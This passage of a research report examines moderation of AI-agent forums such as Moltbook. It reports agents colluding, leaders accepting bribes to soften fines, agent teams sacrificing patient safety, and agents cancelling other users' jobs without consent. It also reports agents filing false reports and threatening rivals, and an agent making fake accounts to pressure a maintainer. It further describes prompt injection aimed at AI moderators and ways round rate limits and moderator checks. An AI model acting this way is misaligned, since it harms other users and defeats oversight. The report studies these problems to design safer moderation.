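Groups that mixed different models give a fairer comparison, because their members could talk whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, all six mixes cooperated at least 99% of the time. Without one, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the five mixes that included Qwen and barely changed in the mix without it. A manager seems to matter most when a group contains a persistent free rider.

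Peer pressure from four Claude agents kept a single free rider, a Qwen agent, contributing almost throughout. But when an unmanaged group included two free riders, Qwen and Grok, they drifted towards contributing nothing. Peer pressure would probably be even weaker on Moltbook, where most of the accounts that posted in the first two months only minted tokens.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written rule with an enforced one. Two agents ran competing firms that sold the same two products and could raise their profits by dividing the market, so that each firm dominated one product. The researchers ran the game 90 times with no rule, 90 times with a ban on collusion in the agents' prompts, and 90 times with a system that looked for signs of collusion and imposed penalties. The penalties rose from a warning to fines and suspension, and firms that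 stopped colluding could return to good standing.

Severe collusion occurred in 45 runs (50%) without a rule and in five (5.6%) with enforcement. The written ban produced no reliable improvement. This is much better evidence for enforcement than Moltbook's rule changes provide, because nothing else was changing at the same time. However, the enforced system also sent notices to the firms, so the fines may not account for the whole reduction. A specific warning may restrain an agent more than a general ban does.

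### When the enforcer is also an agent

An agent with the power to punish can use it badly. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 games in which players could offer payments to a leader who imposed fines. Each of the five players received 10 points a round for 15 rounds, and the same player led throughout. Each point a player contributed returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to every player, depending on the version of the game.

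At the lowest return, a player gained 7 points by contributing nothing, so a fine of less than 7 points would still leave free-riding profitable. Fines also reduced the group's total, because the fined points disappeared. Each contributed point added a net half point to that total, so a one-point fine benefited the group only if it led to more than two extra points of contributions.

Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna gave smaller fines to free riders who offered them payments, even when the leaders were told to put the group's earnings first. Players running on Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely offered payments, but their leaders misjudged the fines and wasted some of the gains from cooperation.

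Baltaji and Varshney also tested whether showing everyone the record of contributions, payments and fines helped, and found mixed effects. When they planted a free rider who always offered the leader a small payment, showing the record reduced the group's earnings, perhaps because other players could see what the free rider was getting away with.

An agent in charge of a submolt could receive similar offers in tokens or upvotes. A public log of moderators' decisions might expose such deals, but members would also need a way to remove the moderator, and elections may not provide one. In the games run by Seyedin and colleagues, groups whose agents all used the same model never replaced an elected manager, and when the job came with a salary, five of the six models offered private deals for votes.

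### Who takes responsibility in a team

Agents can also do harm by leaving problems to someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

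The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000, but it couldn't do both. Catching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost to $1,445 even if everyone else was sent home. The agents had to decide which goal to give up.

Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Testing a model alone, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another kind of team.

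Programmers tended to stay within their assigned part of the work. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice harm or try to fix it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In the sepsis task, these three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage. They explained less of the advantage in the news task, where they were consistently linked to it for only one model.

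Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models in the sepsis task, but not reliably. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't solve the problem either.

The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager publish a document setting out the safety requirements. The lead alone helped some models considerably, while the document alone gave a smaller, less consistent improvement. Teams that had the document didn't test their programs more often, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made decisions more cautious.

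A line in Moltbook's instruction file asking every member to watch for spam would resemble the approach that failed. A submolt would probably do better to give a specific agent that job and the power to remove posts. But the teams in this study shared goals and had a manager to appoint the lead, while forum members have different operators.

### When every user has a separate agent

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings to compare a single agent serving every user with groups in which each agent served a different user. In one setting, the agents of four to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could message each other and 7% if they couldn't.

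A larger share of agents did nothing as groups grew. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in groups of four, compared with 10% in groups of 16, although the two sizes had different sets of jobs. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a moderator who looked only at the group's results would have missed the interference.

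In a simulated clinic, agents booked urgent appointments for patients. Specific written instructions on when to book and what information to use raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. A single agent succeeded 84.3% of the time. House rules against overriding each other's requests also helped when agents arranged shared meals and trips, but the agents still overrode some requests.

The clinic's instructions may have worked because they explained how to do something the agents were already trying to do, whereas the written ban on collusion, which failed, required firms to give up profits they were trying to earn. If so, Moltbook's instruction file can improve the conduct of a well-meaning operator's agent, but it won't stop an agent whose operator wants it to post spam.

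Some agents placed a shared order before reading a message that should have changed it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a server check that blocked each purchase until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of the reruns with the check, compared with 46% without it.

A forum could do the same with warnings by refusing an agent's next post until it had fetched any unread message from a moderator. An ordinary agent would then have the warning in its input before it posted again, though it might still ignore it. A simple script could also fetch the warning without using a language model.

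### Two tests on Moltbook

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* tested 13 agents on Moltbook for a week around April 2026. One had the default settings, four had different personality files, and four ran on different models. The other four had different operating rules, which told them either to act freely or to check each action for accuracy and safety, and either kept or erased their memory between sessions. Each agent ran about 400 times.

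The personality file made the biggest difference to how much agents wrote. The average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 words, for an agent whose file told it to speak rarely, to 261 words, for one meant to explain things. The averages ranged from 96 to 216 words across the four models and from 66 to 93 across the four sets of rules. Caution had no consistent effect on where agents posted. Of the two cautious agents, one posted in 11 submolts, more than any other agent, and the other posted in four.

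These results are better evidence about agents' style than about their obedience, because the researchers didn't measure whether agents broke rules. They also tested only one agent with each configuration, so some differences could be due to chance. But the large effect of the personality file supports the idea that operators can often correct an agent by editing some text.

The agents sometimes reached Moltbook's rate limits. Their sessions then continued but published nothing, so Moltbook's server was enforcing at least some limits by then.

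Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes a test of whether posts could influence other people's agents. The security researchers published posts linking to a harmless page that recorded visits. In less than a week, the page received over 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries. The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of agents. Opening a link is also a small request, so the test doesn't show how many agents would have followed a harmful instruction.

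Moltbook's limits slowed down researchers at Zenity Labs. An account could post once every two hours on its first day and once every half hour after that. Repeating a post led to a 24-hour suspension, and doing it again led to a week-long one. The researchers got around these limits by using more accounts and varying the text, as theory predicts when limits apply to each account separately. They also upvoted their own posts. Their accounts supplied 14 of the 35 upvotes on one post, which shows that one operator can inflate a vote count.

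Crypto spam may have held the campaign back more than Moltbook's rules did, because it pushed new posts out of view within minutes. If Moltbook removed the spam, more agents would see useful posts, but they would also see more attempts to manipulate them. Other agents published their own versions of the researchers' posts, so deleting the originals would not have removed every version.

### From small groups to thousands of operators

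Penalties would probably work less well on Moltbook than they did in the sanction games. A player who loses points in the games can't leave and return under a new name, so the penalty stays with the offender. In several games, agents also had instructions to maximise their earnings, so a fine directly affected their goal. An agent on Moltbook may have no instruction to care about its karma or its account.

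The games also leave out operators, who might respond to a suspension by correcting the agent, replacing the account or doing nothing. Their most common response could matter more than how the model reacts to a penalty.

Diffusion of responsibility is more likely to carry over to forums, since members of a forum have even less reason than members of a team to fix each other's problems. But a few active moderators with enough authority could control the spam, even if thousands of other agents ignored it.

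The Zenity Labs result applies most directly because it involved strangers' agents on the forum itself, though operators may since have moved to models that resist manipulation better. Results from the games, especially the older ones, may also not hold for newer models, because they differed greatly between the models tested.

A more realistic game would let punished players buy new identities at varying prices and let human operators revise their agents' instructions between rounds. Researchers could then see how expensive a new identity has to be before operators correct their agents instead of replacing their accounts.

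## Tests of AI moderators

Moltbook had an AI moderator from its first days. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he had put Clawd Clawderberg, the agent that had helped him build the site, in charge of running it. Clawderberg's jobs were to make announcements, delete spam and ban members who abused the site.

### What is known about Clawd Clawderberg

Most descriptions of Clawderberg's work seem to rest on what Schlicht told journalists. Built In's *Meet Moltbook, the Social Media Site Where AI Agents Run Wild* describes the site as partly run and moderated by the bot. WBUR (2026) calls it the administrator and says it introduced new users to the site's policies. A less reliable blog, SecureMolt's *Moltbook*, says it deletes spam and that the site has no formal content policy. Moltbook doesn't seem to have published how many posts Clawderberg removed, how many members it banned or how often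 it was wrong.

Clawderberg didn't stop spam from flooding Moltbook in its first days, though it may have removed plenty of other spam that outsiders didn't see. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, written after the first weekend, describes two accounts, DonaldTrump and SamAltman, that had both left spam comments on hundreds of posts. Hackerclaw flooded the site the same weekend.

Moltbook's AI moderator could probably act only after a post was public. TBPN Digest's *Matt Schlicht built Moltbook in a weekend* (2026), a summary of an interview from 2 February, reports that Moltbook had not yet built a way to check posts before they went live. The summary presents such a check as a fix for privacy leaks. For example, an agent that helps with tax returns might post its owner's income.

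Later in February, tens of thousands of spam posts disappeared within a week. Clawderberg, Schlicht or an ordinary script could have removed them.

Some posts in Moltbook's data are also marked as spam, which gives a rough idea of how much its systems caught. Zerhoudi and colleagues found the mark on 131,657 posts from the first 40 days, or 10% of the total. But m/general alone held about 533,000 token-minting posts, so at most a quarter of these were marked. Moltbook may not have counted minting as spam, or may have marked more posts after the crawler copied them. It's also unclear whether Clawderberg did the marking.

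After the sale to Meta, Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr were due to start at Meta's AI lab on 16 March, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. Moltbook replaced its five core rules, which had described agents as responsible for what they posted, according to AI News. Digital Today reported that the new terms place all the responsibility on users. Public reports don't establish whether Clawderberg still moderates the site.

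### How an AI moderator reaches a decision

In a typical design, the forum's server sends a language model the text of the rules, the new post and context such as the thread and any earlier warnings to the author. The model returns a label, a short reason and a recommended action. Ordinary code then carries out the action, or holds the post for a person to review if the model's confidence is low.

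*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) used a judge of this kind in simulations of competing agents. The judge, a small model called GPT-5 mini, read the rules and each agent's last three rounds of activity. It then gave a score of 0 (no violation), 0.5 (uncertain) or 1 (clear violation), with a brief justification. Only a score of 1 counted as a violation, but a forum could send every 0.5 to a human moderator.

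The judge was checked against a more expensive one running on GPT-5.4. The two agreed on 81–89% of agents, depending on the simulation, and the cheaper judge tended to miss violations rather than report false ones.

A forum could also ask for a finer score and set thresholds, such as removing posts that score above 0.9 and reviewing those between 0.6 and 0.9. It would have to test those thresholds on posts that people had already judged, because a score of 0.9 from a language model doesn't mean that 90% of such posts break the rules.

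The context given to a moderator matters too. *Spam Patterns on Moltbook* (2026), a blog post apparently written by an agent, describes an account called Undercurrent that posted seven times on one theme. Posts from accounts like this use the right vocabulary and mention real technical concepts, but they all point towards the same product or service. A moderator that sees one post at a time would probably approve all seven.

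Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that a policy written into a prompt can't completely govern what a model does. For example, a rule against "low-effort promotion" leaves the model to decide what counts as low effort, and its decisions may change when the supplier updates it. AutoModerator's rules are cruder, but they change only when a moderator edits them.

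### One day of mistakes

Suppose a forum receives 30,000 posts a day and 15% of them are spam, close to Moltbook's figures for the week after 25 February. That makes 4,500 spam posts and 25,500 good ones. The moderator's detection rate is the share of spam it removes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good posts it removes. The invented rates below illustrate what happens as the forum makes its moderator more cautious.

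| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Spam removed | Spam missed | Good posts removed | Removals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 4,275 | 225 | 1,275 | 23% |
| 90% | 2% | 4,050 | 450 | 510 | 11% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 3,150 | 1,350 | 26 | 0.8% |

With the middle setting, 510 members a day lose a legitimate post. If half of them appeal, and spammers appeal a tenth of the spam removals, the forum gets 255 justified appeals and 405 unjustified ones. At three minutes each, reviewing all 660 takes 33 hours a day, or a little over four full shifts.

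When there is less spam, the same moderator makes mistakes in a larger share of its removals. If only 1% of posts were spam, it would remove 270 spam posts and 594 good ones, so more than two-thirds of its removals would be mistakes. A threshold chosen during a spam wave should therefore be changed after the wave ends.

### How well models match human moderators

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test. The researchers collected 4.3 million moderation actions over five years from 24 Reddit communities that publish their logs, and selected 1,000 cases from each community. In half of the cases, different moderators had taken opposite actions on the same comment. Half of these disputed cases and half of the undisputed ones had ended in removal.

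Six language models had to approve or remove each comment, given the subreddit's name, description and rules. The researchers scored them by macro-F1, which averages performance on approvals and removals. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing on balanced cases would get about 0.5.

The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed cases that only people had handled and 0.59 on disputes involving a bot. It scored about 0.51, hardly better than guessing, on disputes between people and on undisputed cases that involved a bot.

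A model might score better than this at catching spam on Moltbook. The subreddits in the test were mostly political or controversial, and the models saw each comment without the conversation around it. Almost 40% of the comments in the full logs were there because moderators had put a whole thread under review. If the test included such cases, no model could have worked out the decision from the comment alone. When two moderators disagreed, the researchers treated the later action as correct, although the first moderator may have had the better argument.

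The models were much less capable than the best ones available in December 2026. But Llama 70B did better than the newer GPT-5 Mini, so a forum shouldn't assume that a newer model will moderate better without testing it.

Trolling made up almost 10% of the cases moderators disagreed about but only 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading (users of one subreddit arriving together to disrupt another) were also more common among disputed cases. Moderators seldom disagreed about formatting, links or spam. These disputes suggest where a model would most need human help, although they were between moderators and don't measure a model's errors.

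Spam is Moltbook's main problem, so the low rate of disputes over it is encouraging. However, the logs stop in November 2022, when spam was often recognisable from its style or from links to known spam sites. Undercurrent's posts would be harder to recognise.

In disputed cases, Llama 70B's chance of matching a human moderator's decision ranged from about 46% to 60% across typical subreddits. It matched removals more often than approvals, and experienced moderators more often than new ones. Whether a comment was borderline made no clear difference.

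Other studies have found similar difficulties. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found that models were only moderately accurate. They were least accurate on rules particular to one community and did better on rules that nearly every community has, such as those against hate speech. *VASTU* (2026) concludes that models have difficulty recognising a community's values. A 2024 study had reported high accuracy for models given subreddit rules, so results depend heavily on which cases researchers choose.

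People would not get perfect scores on these tests either. In *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026), three people sorted subreddit rules into types. They agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.654, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.62 against their majority choice. Judging posts is a different task, but people who disagree this much about a rule's type will probably also disagree about how to apply it.

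### The cost of a decision

Accuracy tests usually do not report what each decision cost, so a forum has to estimate it. Suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Suppose a small model costs $0.25 per million tokens read and $2 per million written. If the rules, post and context come to 2,000 tokens and the answer to 100, each decision costs $0.0007, and 30,000 decisions a day cost $21.

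A model that reasons at length before answering might write 2,000 tokens instead of 100, which would raise the bill to $135. Checking comments as well would multiply the number of decisions by about six, since Moltbook had roughly five comments for every post in its first 40 days.

A human moderator who earned $15 an hour and spent one minute on each post would cost 25 cents a decision, over 350 times as much as the cheap model. At the same wage, the 33 hours of appeals in the example would cost $495 a day, far more than the model's moderation. A forum that wants to save money should therefore care more about false alarms than about the price of the model.

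### Posts that address the moderator

An AI moderator has to read the posts most likely to contain an attack. A spammer can include text aimed at the moderator, perhaps posing as a message from the forum's staff. If the moderator treats that text as an instruction, it may approve the post. If the moderator can also issue bans, the spammer may be able to get another member banned.

Attempts at manipulation are well documented. Astral Codex Ten found that the SamAltman account posted text resembling prompt injections, and Hackerclaw's flood included fake system commands. Evidence that such text would sway a moderator is less direct. Planted misinformation misled ordinary agents in Zhang and colleagues' replica of Moltbook, but a model that only judges posts may be harder to fool than an agent looking for useful advice. A forum would need to test this on its own moderator.

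Clawderberg was risky because it ran on OpenClaw. Willison considers prompt injection an inherent risk of this kind of software. Platformer attributes the danger to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and the ability to send messages out. The security firm Palo Alto Networks also cites OpenClaw's lasting memory, which lets an attacker plant an instruction in harmless-looking pieces that the agent puts together later. A moderator reads posts from everyone, so an attacker would have many chances to plant those pieces.

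The best defense against prompt injection is to give the model very little power. It can judge each post in a fresh session, with no memory or tools, and choose "approve", "remove" or "refer to a person". Ordinary code would apply the decision to that post only. A successful injection would then let one bad post through without giving the attacker control of the forum. Libera.Chat's policy on language models follows the same reasoning.

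A moderator without memory can't recognise an account like Undercurrent unless the server supplies the account's history. The server could send counts, dates and a list of the sites the account has linked to. This would reveal much of the pattern while including little text that an attacker could control.

### Moderators and posters on the same model

If a spammer's agent and the moderator run on the same model, the agent may write the kind of post that the moderator accepts. The spammer can also test drafts on a private copy of the model and publish only those it approves. Testing works less well if the spammer doesn't know the moderator's exact prompt, although anyone can learn something about the prompt by seeing which posts stay up.

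Moltbook's members may rely heavily on one supplier. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 89% of the agents that named a model in their profile named Claude. Only 1.5% of agents named a model, so the share among all agents could be very different. Even a moderator that used the same model as the members wouldn't necessarily miss the same things they do, and direct evidence on this is lacking.

Using a second model from another company is a sensible precaution. Suppose two moderators each detect 90% of spam with a 2% false-alarm rate, and their mistakes are unrelated. The forum removes a post if both flag it and sends it to a person if only one does. In the earlier example, the forum would automatically remove 3,645 spam posts and about 10 good ones, and both models would miss 45 spam posts. People would have to review another 1,810 posts, which would take 30 hours at one minute each.

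If the two models made identical mistakes, adding the second wouldn't help, and the forum would still let through 450 spam posts and lose 510 good ones. Real models' mistakes are probably somewhere between identical and unrelated. In the Reddit test, models from several companies did worse on the same types of case, so using different suppliers doesn't guarantee unrelated mistakes. The 81–89% agreement between Ye and Steinhardt's two judges doesn't show how far their mistakes overlap either, because both judges could be wrong about the same agent, and both ran on OpenAI models.

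### Appeals and false reports

An agent can file appeals itself, as the one suspended from Toot Wales did, and could do so after every removal. The estimate of 660 appeals a day assumed that most spammers wouldn't appeal. If the author of every removed post in the example appealed once, the forum would receive 4,560 appeals a day, and people would need 228 hours a day to answer them.

Another AI could keep up with the volume of appeals, but spammers could win by appealing repeatedly. If it wrongly accepts 2% of spammers' appeals, and rewording the case makes each attempt an independent chance, a spammer has an 18% chance of winning at least one of ten appeals and a 64% chance of winning at least one of fifty. A forum should therefore allow one appeal per removal and enforce that limit on its server.

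Agents can also abuse a moderation system by reporting members who have done nothing wrong. Ye and Steinhardt tested this in three simulations: marketing products on social media, competing to provide a chatbot service, and sharing a fishery. Half the agents in each were "bad". Some were prompted to win at all costs, while others ran on models that the researchers had trained on bad advice or insecure code unrelated to the simulations. At first, any report immediately removed its target.

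Although nobody had told them to, the agents trained on bad material filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot simulations, seemingly to get rid of competitors. As a result, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same kind of agent mostly reported real violations, probably because overfishing by others reduced its own catch. In a few cases, bad agents tried to recruit others to file reports or threatened their rivals.

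Ye and Steinhardt then gave each agent a reliability score that fell when the agent filed false reports, with larger penalties for repeated ones. Their best version wrongly removed good agents half as often as the original system while removing the same share of bad ones, but no version was best in every setting.

A forum could score appeals in the same way, so that an account with a long run of rejected appeals would wait longer for an answer to its next one. The simulations didn't test appeals or let removed agents return under new names. Removed agents could do this on Moltbook, so new accounts would need to start with little credibility.

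### Human review and public logs

People can't review everything an AI moderator does, but they may be able to review its permanent bans. Zerhoudi and colleagues propose using automated detection to decide which posts human moderators see first. In their data, a few accounts wrote much of the harmful content, so a few carefully checked bans could have removed a lot of it.

Human reviewers would not be able to keep up with a wave of new accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 68,629 new agents in the week after 8 February, and reviewing each for one minute would have taken over 1,100 hours. The AI could then pause accounts automatically, since a pause is easy to reverse, and leave permanent bans to people.

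Reddit's logs show why bots need this kind of supervision. When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it removed the comment 95% of the time, and people often restored it. One filter removed a comment containing "entrenched" because the word includes "tren", which the filter blocked as part of a ban on transgender topics. These bots were mostly keyword filters. A language model should avoid such crude errors, but it will make other kinds.

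How often people had to correct bots is less certain. Alipour and colleagues report that 87% of disputed sequences began with a bot and ended with a person, but also that 54% of the actions in disputed cases were in disputes between people only. Both figures could be correct only if the disputes between people involved about 14 times as many actions each as the others, which seems unlikely.

Researchers could examine these decisions only because the 24 subreddits had chosen to publish their logs. Moltbook could do the same for its AI moderator, listing the rule, the action, the reason, the model used and the result of any appeal. Outsiders could then calculate how often people overturned its decisions, and whether that changed when Moltbook switched models. Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments in the Reddit logs had a usable reason attached. A language model can write a reason for every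 decision, although that reason may not be what produced the decision.

Agents will read a public log on an agent forum, so if the log reproduces the text of removed posts, it could pass on the prompt injections that the moderator had just caught. The public version should identify each post by number, and only human auditors should see the text. Reddit's public log didn't need this precaution.

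## Case reports: who controls an agent account

To punish someone fairly for a post, a forum has to know who controlled the account at the time, though a moderator can judge the post itself without knowing who sent it. In its first few days, Moltbook could not reliably tell who controlled an account because its database was open to anyone who found it.

### The open database

Moltbook kept its records on Supabase, which hosts databases for websites. Supabase gives each site a key for reaching its database, and visitors can find the key in the site's code. This is safe if the site also sets rules about which records each visitor may read or change, but Moltbook hadn't set them. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the firm's researchers found the key within minutes of browsing the site, and that when they sent the database a request, it responded as if they were administrators.

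About 4.75 million records were exposed, including 1.5 million agents' API keys, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. In some of those conversations, agents had shared OpenAI API keys, which a thief could have used at the owner's expense.

Anyone with an agent's Moltbook key could post, comment and send messages as that agent. Each agent's record also contained its claim token, the code an operator uses to take ownership. A stranger might have been able to use this token to become the recorded owner of an unclaimed agent, but Wiz doesn't report testing this.

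Intruders could also rewrite existing posts without an agent's key. Wiz's researchers replaced the text of one live post with a note about their test. They reported the flaw at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook blocked access to the agents' keys at 23:29. But posts remained editable for another 75 minutes, and Moltbook didn't close the last gap until 01:00. Moltbook also went offline temporarily and reset every key, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*.

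Wiz doesn't say how long the database had been open or whether anyone had abused it. Another security researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently found the same flaw, and 404 Media reported it. The forum was only three days old, so two independent discoveries suggest others could easily have found the flaw too.

### What the breach does to the fairness of a ban

Suppose a moderator finds a scam in an agent's post from 30 January. The agent may have written it, or its operator may have typed it. Somebody with a stolen key could also have posted it, or an intruder could have rewritten a harmless post. All four cases would look the same on the site. Banning the account would penalize the right operator in the first two cases and a victim in the others.

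According to The Next Web, the post that most alarmed the public, about agents developing a secret channel humans couldn't read, came from a person who had used the flaw to post under an agent's credentials. If the report is right, banning the account would have punished the agent's operator for a stranger's hoax.

Hackerclaw's flood of posts is harder to attribute because it happened on 31 January, the day Wiz reported the flaw. A thief could have been using the account. But some of the posts asked for upvotes and follows, which would benefit the account's owner more than a thief who could lose access at any time. The owner is therefore more likely to be responsible, though the posts alone don't prove it.

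Wiz also warned that the breach called votes and karma scores into question, because the database key initially allowed changes to every table. One record it published, for an agent called KingMolt, showed 502,223 karma and 18 followers. Intruders could have given accounts karma directly, which might explain some scores that votes can't account for. Nobody has shown that this happened, but a forum that grants privileges for karma shouldn't count any earned before the repair.

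When an established account suddenly misbehaves, a forum could first revoke its key and pause the account until the operator collects a new one. This locks out anyone who stole the old key and lets the operator keep the account's name and record. If the abuse resumes under the new key, theft is a much less plausible explanation. Dishonest operators could still blame a thief for their first offence, so a forum might accept that explanation only once.

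Moltbook could have reduced the damage by storing a hash of each key instead of the key. A hash is a scrambled version that lets a server check a key but is practically impossible to reverse. Someone who copied the table of hashes couldn't have used it to post as the agents, although they could still have edited posts until Moltbook fixed the permissions.

### People posting as agents

In the first week, the *Wired* journalist Reece Rogers showed that a person could post on Moltbook without using the database flaw. Wiz found no check on whether an AI had written a post. Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, told Huamani that nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or a person posing as one. Moltbook later introduced a maths puzzle, but that didn't make it possible to tell the two apart.

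This kind of infiltration matters less to a moderator deciding whom to sanction than to readers who want to know what agents do on their own. If Rogers had posted spam, banning his account would have affected the right person, whether he typed it or told an agent to write it. But a forum does have to prevent people from posting through other people's accounts.

### 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners

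Wiz based its conclusion that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" on the average of 88 registered agents per owner, which isn't good evidence for it. Moltbook didn't limit registrations, so a program could register as many accounts as its author liked. According to Huamani, Nagli said he had directed his own AI agent to register a million.

If Nagli's million accounts were among the 1.5 million, the other owners average about 29 each. That is probably still too high, because agents can register before anyone claims them, and many of the remaining accounts may have had no owner. If each of the 17,000 owners had claimed one agent, only about 1% of registered agents would have had an owner.

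An average of 88 agents per owner fits many distributions. For example, if 16,999 people had one agent each and one person had the other 1,483,001, the average would still be 88. Wiz didn't publish how many agents each owner had, which would show how many people ran fleets. Given what Nagli did with one script, an operator could have had 88 agents, but the average doesn't show that such operators are common.

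Later data show the opposite pattern, with nearly every X account linked to exactly one agent, but this doesn't rule out fleets either. A copy of Moltbook's skill file on ClawHub, a directory of add-ons for OpenClaw, contains the rule "One bot per X account". The copy is undated, but it includes features that Moltbook added in February. If Moltbook was enforcing the rule by the time researchers collected the data, someone with 50 agents would have needed 50 X accounts and would have appeared in the data as 50 separate owners. Zerhoudi and colleagues' conclusion that Moltbook has no bot farms may therefore just reflect the forum's rule.

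A moderator needs to know how many operators control the accounts that post. Neither the Wiz average nor the count of X accounts gives that number.

### Claims by public post and email

Moltbook's oldest way of linking an agent to its operator is a public post on X. A screenshot published by Willison shows that the homepage at launch called this step "Tweet to verify ownership". The post proves control of the X account only on the day of the claim, so an operator who later sells the agent's key may remain the recorded owner.

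Claiming an agent also makes its link to its owner public. Moltbook profiles can show the owner's X name, biography and follower count, and the skill file encourages agents to check these details before following one another. Moderators can check them too, but this exposes owners who would rather not have their names next to everything their agents write.

Moltbook later added an email step. An email address is weaker evidence of identity than an established X account, because anyone can create a new address in a minute. It is mainly useful to moderators as a way to reach the operator. Confirming an address also gives the operator a dashboard for viewing the agent's activity and replacing a lost or stolen key. An operator who claimed an agent before the email step existed can add an address, but must also verify the X account. This should stop someone who has stolen only the agent's key from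 taking over the dashboard by adding their own address.

Replacing keys may create a loophole because, according to the skill file, Moltbook tracks rate limits separately for each API key. If this is literally true, an operator who has used the daily limit of 50 comments could get a new key and post 50 more. Moltbook could prevent this by counting comments per account, or preferably per operator.

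Both checks assume that the operator completes them. But many people give OpenClaw agents access to their email and web browser, so an agent with enough access could open the claim link, confirm the address and publish the post on X itself. Agents may also create accounts their operators didn't ask for. In a July test described by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 made fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, though no real-world harm resulted. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent had open internet access with some safety filters off, and other agents later found and reused accounts it had left behind.

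### The March reset and Meta's registry

Days after Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, the forum invalidated all API keys for the second time. *Meta Acquires Moltbook* (2026), a blog post, quotes an X user named Prakash who listed the changes. To get a new key, an operator had to pass "human verification", be at least 13, and accept the forum's new terms.

The list doesn't include the verification method, which matters a lot. One person could pass a simple human check like Reddit's for many agents. An identity document would show who the operator was and make it harder to register repeatedly. But checking documents costs money, and many operators wouldn't hand one over just so their agent could post on a forum.

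Making everyone pass a check again has some value even if the check is weak, because stolen and secretly sold keys stop working and agents whose operators have lost interest drop out. The March reset's contribution to the later fall in active agents is hard to measure because activity was already declining and the forum changed owners at the same time.

In an internal post obtained by Axios and quoted by The Decoder, Meta's Vishal Shah described "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) reports that Meta publicly praised Moltbook's founders for their "always-on directory" for connecting agents.

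A registry is only as reliable as its entry checks. When Shah wrote the post, Moltbook's main proof of ownership was still a claim on X, so a registry built from those claims would have included every throwaway X account behind an agent. A shared registry could still help by letting several forums recognise the same agent and contact the same owner. That would make a good record more valuable and its loss more serious.

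| Method | What it proves | Cost to the operator | How someone could run many agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public post on X | Control of an X account that day | A public link to the agent | Open more X accounts |
| Email | Control of an inbox | A few minutes | Open more inboxes |
| Simple human check | A person took part | A few seconds or minutes | Pass it repeatedly |
| Identity document | Probably who the person is | Privacy, and perhaps a fee | Borrow or forge documents |
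| Registry | Whatever its entry checks prove | Those checks and a lasting record | Enter under several identities |

A forum could reserve expensive checks for operators who want more than the usual privileges. Anyone could run one agent after confirming an email address, for example, while a firm that wanted to run a hundred would have to identify itself. Spammers could still sign up with extra email addresses, so the forum would have to set low limits on agents without further verification.

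### 1F916, where the key is the member

1F916, a small agent forum, doesn't try to identify operators. When an agent registers, the forum gives it a secret key, once. Under its published rules, "Whoever holds the key IS the citizen." Registration doesn't require an email address or a human to claim the agent.

1F916 avoids some of Moltbook's problems because it has no list of owners for an intruder to steal, and its moderators don't have to decide whether the person using an account is its rightful owner. The forum also doesn't depend on telling people and agents apart. Its welcome text tells humans that "nothing at the door stops you from posting by hand" (quoted in Rheingold, 2026).

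A member whose key is stolen has no obvious way to recover the account. The thief and the victim hold the same proof of identity, and there is no email address or X account to show who registered first. If the thief posts spam, a ban also removes the victim's reputation. Moltbook's dashboard gives operators a better chance of recovering an account.

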